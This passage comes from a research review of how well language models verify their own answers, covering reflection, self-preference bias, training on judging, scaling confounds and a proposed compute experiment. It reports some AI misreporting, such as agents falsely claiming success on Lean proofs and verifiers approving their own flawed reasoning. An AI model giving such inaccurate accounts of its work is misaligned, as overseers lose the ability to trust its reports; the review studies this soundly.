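*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this in eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and two of the distilled DeepSeek models. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions per model on five sets of mathematics problems and used another model to find every point at which a solution reached a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

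More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

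These results support Lu and colleagues' explanation in one respect. An improvement of 1.4 to 3.5 points is close to the 1.7 to 3.6 points that Song and colleagues' more accurate base models gained from a separate check on GSM8K. The problems and models differ, but a reasoning model may gain this modest benefit before it finishes its answer.

They also show that the built-in checks leave many errors for a second check to find. On the hardest sets, the models still failed 20% to 70% of the problems. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and notices slips in 10 of them when it looks back. If it looks back while solving, 30 wrong answers remain, and a later check by the same model finds few of them because it overlooks the same things again. Lu and colleagues' explanation can't mean that no errors are left to correct, but it still works if repeated checks miss the same errors.

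Kang and colleagues' count misses any checking a model does before its first answer, so it may understate the benefit. But learning to write checks can also help a model in ways other than correcting its answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after either one or six candidate answers, keeping the amount of text equal. The models trained on the longer solutions did 4.05 points better, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

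### Do models favour their own reasoning?

Lu and colleagues offer evidence for another explanation, that models tend to accept reasoning that resembles their own. They compared the written solutions of 12 models and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were similar to their own. Across families, similar solver-verifier pairs also gained less. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when they assigned a higher probability to the solver's text, a second measure of similarity. Within families, though, gain did not fall as this probability rose.

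Post-training seems to make models worse at checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions and found that the post-trained models accepted their own errors more often and gained less from self-verification. The same training made them better at judging answers from other model families, so they hadn't lost the general ability to judge.

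But in these comparisons, post-training changes the answers as well as the verifier. It improved problem-solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, so the post-trained models had fewer errors to find, and probably harder ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder for verifiers to detect, which would lower the gain even if the models didn't favour their own answers.

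To isolate one form of bias, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Chat formats, unlike plain text, mark who wrote what. P(True) was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The effect on P(True) was smaller in the larger model of every family, falling from 16 to 7 points in Qwen3, for example. When the models stated a percentage instead, the effect grew with size in Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

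This bias can't explain Lu and colleagues' results, because their prompt presented every answer as a student's. If their verifiers favoured their own work, they must have been responding to its content. *Verification Mirage* (2026) offers some evidence of this from questions about medical images. Models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and the preference was stronger for wrong answers. A general preference for familiar text should apply equally to right and wrong answers, so the difference suggests that the verifier shares the misconception that produced the error.

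*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that a program could check, and found little or no bias toward the models' own writing. It describes this bias as clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having a base model and its post-trained version judge the same two sets of solutions, one written by each. If the post-trained model accepts more errors than the base model only in its own set, that would suggest bias. If both models accept more errors in the post-trained model's set than in the base model's, the post-trained model's errors are harder to spot. The unprompted checks need another test, such as having Qwen3 solve the problems with its written thinking switched off. If a separate check then became useful again, Lu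 and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

### Stricter checks and fuller evidence

A post-trained model may still have some further ability to judge its own answers even when a single verdict yields almost no gain. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, a post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters filtered its own solutions through three kinds of check. The strictest version repeated each check five times and kept only solutions that passed all fifteen. If the checks were independent, and a correct solution had a 97% chance of passing each one and a wrong solution 80%, then 63% of correct solutions would survive but only 4% of wrong ones. Real checks by one model surely aren't fully independent.

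Training on eight solutions per question, minus those the filter rejected, raised the model's score by 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 points on another mathematics competition. Training can help for reasons unrelated to the filter, so the coding results are more informative. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding, while training on filtered ones made it better. The checks must therefore have carried useful information, even though this model family gained almost nothing from the single verdict used by Lu and colleagues.

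The amount of reasoning that the verifier can read matters too. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several versions of one model, with the best performing about as well as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each version judged its own work on mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following tasks, from either the final answer alone or the full reasoning. The average judging scores were:

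| Reinforcement learning on | From final answer | From full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Using tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Each of the five kinds of training improved the model's judgments of its final answers, but only training on tool use improved its judgments of its full reasoning. The paper suggests that using tools teaches a model to keep evaluating intermediate results. Training on all five at once badly damaged this ability, although the model still solved problems well.

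The improvement from final answers may be partly illusory. The version trained on mathematics solved 77.7% of AIME 2024 problems and scored 81.2 when judging its final answers. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, it would have scored nearly as high by approving every answer.

When given the full reasoning, the same version judged 93.8% of its answers correctly. Since 22% of those answers were wrong, it must have rejected at least seven in ten of its errors, far more than Lu and colleagues' results would suggest. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the model may partly have recognised the hard ones from their long, confused solutions.

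### Training a model to check itself

Developers can also reward models directly for judging answers correctly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used GRPO to train three post-trained Qwen2.5 models in two ways. They rewarded one set for solving mathematics problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions. For the second set, they balanced right and wrong solutions in every batch so that a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

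In the smallest model, training on solving did not improve self-verification, even on the same problems, while training on judging did. The researchers also had all the models judge solutions written by a distilled DeepSeek model. The shares of correct verdicts were:

| Parameters | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
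| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Before this training, the largest model was 19 points ahead of the smallest. Training on solving widened the gap to 23 points, and training on judging reduced it to 7. After 1,000 training steps on judging, the smallest model did better than the model with twice its parameters had done before this training. Comparing finished models could therefore show a steep or shallow trend with size depending on what their developers rewarded, even if their pretraining were identical.

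The better verdicts also helped somewhat in choosing answers. Before training on judging, adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote among its solutions left accuracy about the same on three benchmarks and lowered it by 3.6 points on a fourth. After the training, adding the verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH problems and 1.4 on Olympiad problems, and no longer changed it on the benchmark where it had fallen.

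Training on judging improved solving about as much as training on solving did. On average over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of problems after training on judging, 38.9% after training on solving, and 40.3% after alternating between the two. Its solutions were about a quarter as long after training on judging as after training on solving. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models may benefit less.

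Developers of much larger models have adopted similar methods. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own solutions. It describes a training phase that rewards the model for judging its solutions, used whenever its problem-solving stops improving. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to find and fix faults in its own proofs before submitting them, with a further check on whether the faults were real. Singh and colleagues found that training a model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its solutions worked better than training it only to solve problems.

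### Frontier models in 2026

The newest models can report very accurately on their own success when software can check the work. *AutoformBench* (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, to write advanced mathematics in the formal language Lean. Of 2,969 final reports of success or failure, 2,959 matched an independent grader's verdict. The other ten were all false claims of success, four of them from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Because software can check whether Lean code is valid, an agent's report may largely repeat a tool's result. These reports are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would judge an ordinary written argument.

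Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, though mostly on proofs that other models had written. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on expert-graded Olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 87.7% for Gemini. The open models accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but rejected correct ones about as often.

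Much of this difference came from the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning, or filled in a missing step and then approved the result. Naik and colleagues combined twelve judgments from eight prompts, some of which looked for specific kinds of error, and accepted a proof only if at least eight judgments were favourable. This raised the small Qwen3.5 model's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, ahead of both frontier models. The frontier models were tested only with single prompts, so they might have improved too. The comparison can't show whether the trend with pretraining compute continues, because the models differ in post-training and the study doesn't report how much compute went into each.

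## How much of the trend is caused by pretraining compute?

Comparing base models removes the effects of post-training, but base models still differ in more than compute. The relative gap could rise because of better answers, different training text, or how researchers score the verdicts. Harder errors lower the gap and may hide part of a real improvement.

### Better answers raise the relative gap by themselves

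Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. As a verifier, it accepts a share t of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f). Subtracting p and dividing by the room for improvement, 1 − p, gives

relative gap = p(t − f) ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is a derivation from the definitions, not a result that Song and colleagues report. It shows that the relative gap depends on accuracy as well as on the verifier. Take an invented verifier that always accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones:

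| Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 20% |
| 75% | 6.8 | 27% |

Even with a fixed verifier, the absolute gap rises and then falls, while the relative gap keeps rising. Rejecting a wrong answer has the same effect as replacing it with a random draw from the accepted answers, and that draw is more likely to be correct when the model is more accurate.

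Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If r = t ÷ f, the formula becomes

relative gap = p(r − 1) ÷ (1 + p(r − 1)).

For a weak verifier, with r close to 1, the relative gap is roughly p × (r − 1), so doubling the accuracy p nearly doubles it.

The table applies the formula to the GSM8K results for reasoned scores. A smaller model's accuracy and relative gap determine r. That r and a larger model's accuracy then give the relative gap the larger model would have had if judging had stayed the same. Each family starts at a model that solved about half of the problems, except Llama 2, which starts at its smallest model.

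| Family and sizes (billions) | Accuracy | Smaller model's relative gap | Larger model's, if r were unchanged | Larger model's, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 | 12% to 48% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| Yi-1.5, 6 to 34 | 56% to 74% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-1.5, 4 to 72 | 50% to 75% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 to 70 | 46% to 74% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 | 49% to 72% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
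| Qwen-2, 1.5 to 72 | 49% to 82% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 14.3% |

Better answers alone would produce about a tenth of the rise in Llama 2, a fifth in Yi-1.5, and between a third and a half in Qwen-1.5 and the two newer Llama families. In Qwen-2 they would produce more than the whole rise. However, the largest Qwen-2 model's published figure seems to be a copying mistake, and if it is, better answers would produce about two-thirds of the rise.

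These shares are rough, partly because the calculation assumes that a model's r is the same on every problem. They also depend on which factor changes first, since accuracy and r multiply each other. In Llama 2, better answers alone would lift the relative gap from 0.4% to 1.6%, and better judging alone to 3.2%, so most of the rise to 12.2% requires both.

Pretraining compute still causes this part of the trend, but by making the answers more accurate rather than by improving self-verification.

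### Models with equal accuracy

Comparing models with similar accuracy controls for the effect of accuracy. Four of Song and colleagues' models solved between 48% and 50% of the GSM8K problems, and three others solved between 74% and 76%.

Estimating their compute requires token counts. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, list 2.4 trillion tokens for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) also lists 15 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The relative gaps, in percent, are:

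| Model | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Accuracy | Reasoned score | Reasoned binary | One-token | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 4 billion | 58 | 50.2% | 6.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2, 1.5 billion | 63 | 48.8% | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 720 | 49.3% | 7.0 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 840 | 48.4% | 12.2 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| Qwen-2, 7 billion | 294 | 76.4% | 13.7 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 17.2 |
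| Qwen-1.5, 72 billion | 1,296 | 74.6% | 15.0 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 6,300 | 74.2% | 13.2 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 11.3 |

Among the models near 50%, the two Llama models were pretrained with 11 to 15 times as much compute as the two Qwen models. The Llama models have clearly larger relative gaps with reasoned binary verdicts and tournaments, but almost the same gaps with one-token verdicts. With reasoned scores, the format used for the main trend, one of the Qwen models has a larger relative gap than one of the Llama models.

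This is weak evidence that compute helps beyond accuracy. If the order of the four models were random, the two Llama models would still take the top two places in one format out of six on average. Both high-compute models are also Meta's and both low-compute models are Alibaba's, so any difference between the developers' methods would look like an effect of compute. A model that took over ten times the compute to reach the same mathematics score was probably trained on text with less mathematics in it. It may read and follow instructions better than its GSM8K score suggests, which would help it as a judge.

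Near 75%, pretraining compute varies 21-fold, but the relative gap doesn't rise steadily with compute in any of the four formats. The Llama 3 model used the most compute and has the smallest relative gap in three of them.

The two Llama models near 50% used similar amounts of compute, one with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the other with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. If compute alone determined the relative gap, their gaps should have been about equal, but the 70-billion-parameter model did better in all four formats. This suggests that parameters may matter more than tokens, though it is only one pair of models, and their training text differed.

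A regression can use more of the data, from the 18 models with known token counts. This assumes that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on as many tokens as the 8-billion one. With reasoned scores, accuracy accounts for 85% of the variation in the relative gap, and the logarithm of compute for 61%. A tenfold increase in compute goes with a 4.8-point rise in the gap, but only a 1.0-point rise among models of equal accuracy, with a standard error of about 1 point. With reasoned binary verdicts, the rise shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.7 among models of equal accuracy, with a standard error of 1.3. Models from one family resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these standard errors.

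The regression depends mostly on differences between model families. Within a family, accuracy and compute rise together so closely (their correlation in Qwen-1.5 is 0.98) that no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

The compute figures are uncertain too. Yang and colleagues give 3 trillion tokens for all Qwen-1.5 models, while Ruan and colleagues list 2.4 trillion for the three smallest, 4 trillion for the next three and 3 trillion for the largest. With Ruan and colleagues' counts, the family's slope falls from 6.0 to 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a straight line explains 83% of the variation instead of 89%.

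### Differences in the training text

Developers who increase compute usually change the training text too. For Qwen-2, Yang and colleagues added code and mathematics to the pretraining data, and used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor text and write new text. Some of what Qwen-2 learned therefore depends on the compute used to train and run those earlier models, which the formula 6 × N × D leaves out.

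Such differences can distort a comparison between Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 far more easily than one between two Llama 2 models, which trained on the same number of tokens. They are also unlikely to affect comparisons among the four Anthropic models of Kadavath and colleagues, which share a training setup and each trained on 850 billion tokens. The improvement of P(True) with size in that family is therefore hard to attribute to differences in training text.

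Kadavath and colleagues tested two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different text and found them almost equally good at predicting their own successes on trivia. This suggests that changing the pretraining text doesn't always affect this ability much. But trivia needs no checking procedure, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

The training text most likely affects verification through the examples of checking it contains. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included people verifying mathematics, which would help explain why the models could judge GSM8K solutions but not sudoku grids. If one token in a million belongs to a worked check, 2 trillion training tokens include 2 million tokens of such checks, and 15 trillion include 15 million. More compute would then improve verification partly by supplying more examples of it, and a developer could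 get the same benefit with less compute by adding such examples to the training data.

This can't fully explain the rise in Llama 2. If all three sizes were trained on the same examples, the larger ones must have learned more from them or relied on more general abilities. Nobody has counted the worked checks in any of these families' training text, or removed them to see what happens.

### Thresholds and missing phrases

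Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best for most models and reported results on the same problems, which usually makes results look too good. Here it seems to have affected the regularity of the trend more than the size of the gaps. Raising the minimum score from 8 to 9 increases the absolute gap in 18 of the 21 models. But the larger model then has the larger relative gap in only 31 of the 35 same-family pairs, down from 34.

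Using one fixed cutoff for every model can also exaggerate a trend, because a small model may rank its solutions well but score them in the wrong range. This happened with one-token verdicts. For Llama 3, keeping each problem's top fifth of solutions gives relative gaps of 9.6% at 8 billion parameters and 16.1% at 70 billion, a rise of 6.5 points. Keeping every solution that scores at least 0.7 gives −0.9% and 16.7%, a rise of 17.6 points from the same verdicts. The reasoned scores behind the main trend also use a fixed cutoff, so part of that slope may come from smaller models using the ten-point scale differently.

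The answer format causes another problem. The reasoned-score prompt tells the model to give a solution 1 out of 10 if it lacks a set phrase introducing the final answer. A model can therefore raise accuracy by spotting a missing phrase, without checking any mathematics. Suppose an invented judge does only that, and 5% of solutions lack the phrase and count as wrong:

| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after | Relative gap |
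|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 78.9% | 15.8% |

These relative gaps are close to those of the Qwen-1.5 models with 4 billion parameters (6.9%) and 72 billion parameters (15.0%), even though the judge can't do arithmetic at all. If the more accurate model left the phrase out only 1% of the time, its relative gap would be 3%.

Some solutions did lack the required phrase. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered solutions, accuracy rose by more than the gap. They attribute the excess to the models learning the required format, because after fine-tuning, stricter and more lenient methods of extracting the answer gave the same accuracy. They don't report how many of the original errors were due to missing phrases.

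Format errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The one-token prompt doesn't mention the phrase, and most models still gained from it. The largest Qwen-2 model also raised the accuracy of the smallest one's solutions from 26% to 48%. If it did this only by rejecting incomplete solutions, 45% of the smallest model's solutions must have lacked the phrase. Regrading the solutions by their final number, wherever it appears, would show how much of the gap remains.

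The small number of models per family is another reason for caution, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise in all six families with published GSM8K results. The six are not fully independent, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have much in common, as do Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.

### Confidence that barely changes

Studies of calibration have a similar problem with accuracy. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. On both ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, the median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model. The results for Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge were:

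| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy plus error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 49.7 | 83.4 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 21.0 | 87.5 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 22.9 | 97.9 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 4.3 | 92.2 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 2.3 | 94.1 | 0.655 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. This average varies far less than accuracy does. The calibration error nearly disappears because accuracy rises to the level of confidence, which was always high. Shen draws the same conclusion for the study as a whole.

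A two-parameter correction fitted on 200 graded questions reduced the smallest model's calibration error on ARC-Challenge to 2.2 points, about the same as the largest model's uncorrected error. But the correction does not change the order of the scores, so they still barely separated the smallest model's right answers from its wrong ones.

AUROC rises somewhat with size in this family, to 0.655 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. The larger models seem a little better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall in calibration error suggests. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this ability, since Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509, which is close to chance.

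Shen's finding is about percentages that post-trained models state in words. It doesn't explain the P(True) results of Kadavath and colleagues, whose base models also improved in AUROC.

The study also found that one common version of TruthfulQA always lists the correct option first, so a model that always picked the first letter would score 100%. Shen shuffled the options, which brought the score for that strategy down to about 25%. If models of different sizes favour the first position to different degrees, a test with this flaw can show a trend with size that is unrelated to knowledge or judgment.

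### Harder errors hide some of the improvement

Larger models make errors that are harder to detect, a confounder that works against the trend. Kadavath and colleagues and Song and colleagues both found this when they had models judge each other's answers. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 post-trained models judged one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to reason consistently from an early mistake. If the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, its r is 3.0 for Llama's solutions and 1.1 for Qwen3's, even though its ability is the same.

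Song and colleagues' results for Qwen-2 show how much improvement this can hide. The average accuracies before and after filtering imply these values of r, treating all problems alike:

| Judge | Judging the smallest model's solutions | Judging its own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 7 billion | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 72 billion | 2.58 | 1.17 |

Judging improves greatly with scale when models judge a fixed set of solutions, but only a little beyond 1.5 billion parameters when they judge their own. Rising accuracy therefore makes the relative gap overstate the improvement in judging, while errors that are harder to detect make the gap understate it. The published trend combines both effects. Part of the largest judge's advantage may come from solving the problem itself and comparing answers, which works well for catching a weak model's mistakes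 but poorly for catching its own mistakes.

### An experiment that would isolate compute

A decisive experiment would train every model on the same mix of text and vary only the parameters and tokens. Model families trained this way are rare. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) needed one for *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, which studies how often models solve mathematics problems, and Pythia was the only suitable public family they knew of. It has many sizes, many checkpoints per size and a published token count for every checkpoint, and it covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. They note that other families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, lack either enough checkpoints or token counts for each model.

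With Pythia, they could compare two formulas for the rate at which models solve problems:

−log(solve rate) = E + K ÷ C^α,

−log(solve rate) = E + A ÷ N^β + B ÷ D^γ.

The first formula uses only compute, C, while the second treats parameters, N, and tokens, D, separately. The other letters are constants to fit. The second formula fitted the models more closely, but was not much better at predicting the model trained with the most compute. Both formulas predicted that model reliably only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute.

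Pythia is too weak for a study of self-verification. Its largest model was trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, slightly less than the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, which gained only about one point from judging its own solutions. Song and colleagues saw no improvement from self-verification in Pythia. The OLMo-2 checkpoints that Shah and colleagues tested used much more compute but cover only three sizes.

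A small grid of new models would be enough to begin with. This one has three sizes and three amounts of text, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs:

| Parameters | 0.25 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| 16 billion | 24 | 96 | 384 |

Three of the models use 24 × 10²¹ FLOPs, divided differently between parameters and tokens. If they judge answers equally well, compute is a good predictor of this ability. If the 16-billion-parameter model does best, size matters more than the amount of text. Each model should come from a complete training run, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end and a checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't benefited from that. All nine runs together would take about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, slightly less than Meta used to train the 8-billion-parameter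 Llama 3.1 model.

Every model would then judge the same answers, which removes the effects of the model's own accuracy and of errors that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* offers a good template. It uses eight answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. Researchers would average several verdicts per answer and choose each model's prompt using separate problems. The main result would be AUROC calculated within each question, which doesn't depend on a threshold or on a model's ability to recognise hard problems.

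Each model would also judge its own answers to those problems, since a fixed set of answers measures only verification in general. Comparing the two results would show how much of the improvement larger models lose because their own errors are harder to catch. Repeating the three equal-compute runs on text without worked checks of mathematics would show how much of the ability depends on training on such checks, and would take another 7.2 × 10²² FLOPs.
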